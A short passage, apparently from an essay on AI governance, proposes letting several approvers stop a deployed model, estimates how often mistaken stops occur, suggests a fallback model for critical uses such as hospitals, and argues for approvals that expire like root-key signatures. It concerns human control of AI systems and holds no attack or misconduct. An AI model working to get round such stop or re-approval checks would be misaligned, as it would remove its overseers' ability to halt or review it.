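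Stopping a model can also do harm. A hospital may depend on it, and mistaken stops become more frequent as more people are able to stop it. If five people can each stop a model and each does so wrongly in one month out of a hundred, about 5% of months will have a mistaken stop. That seems acceptable for most products, since the approvers can restart the model once they have looked into it. Where an interruption could endanger people, the company should keep an older approved model ready to take over.

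Approvals can also expire. Each signature made with the internet's root key is valid for at most 21 days, which limits how long a mistake can last. If the approval of an AI model lapsed after a few months, a chief executive who wanted to keep it running would need new signatures from the approvers, who would by then know how people had used it.
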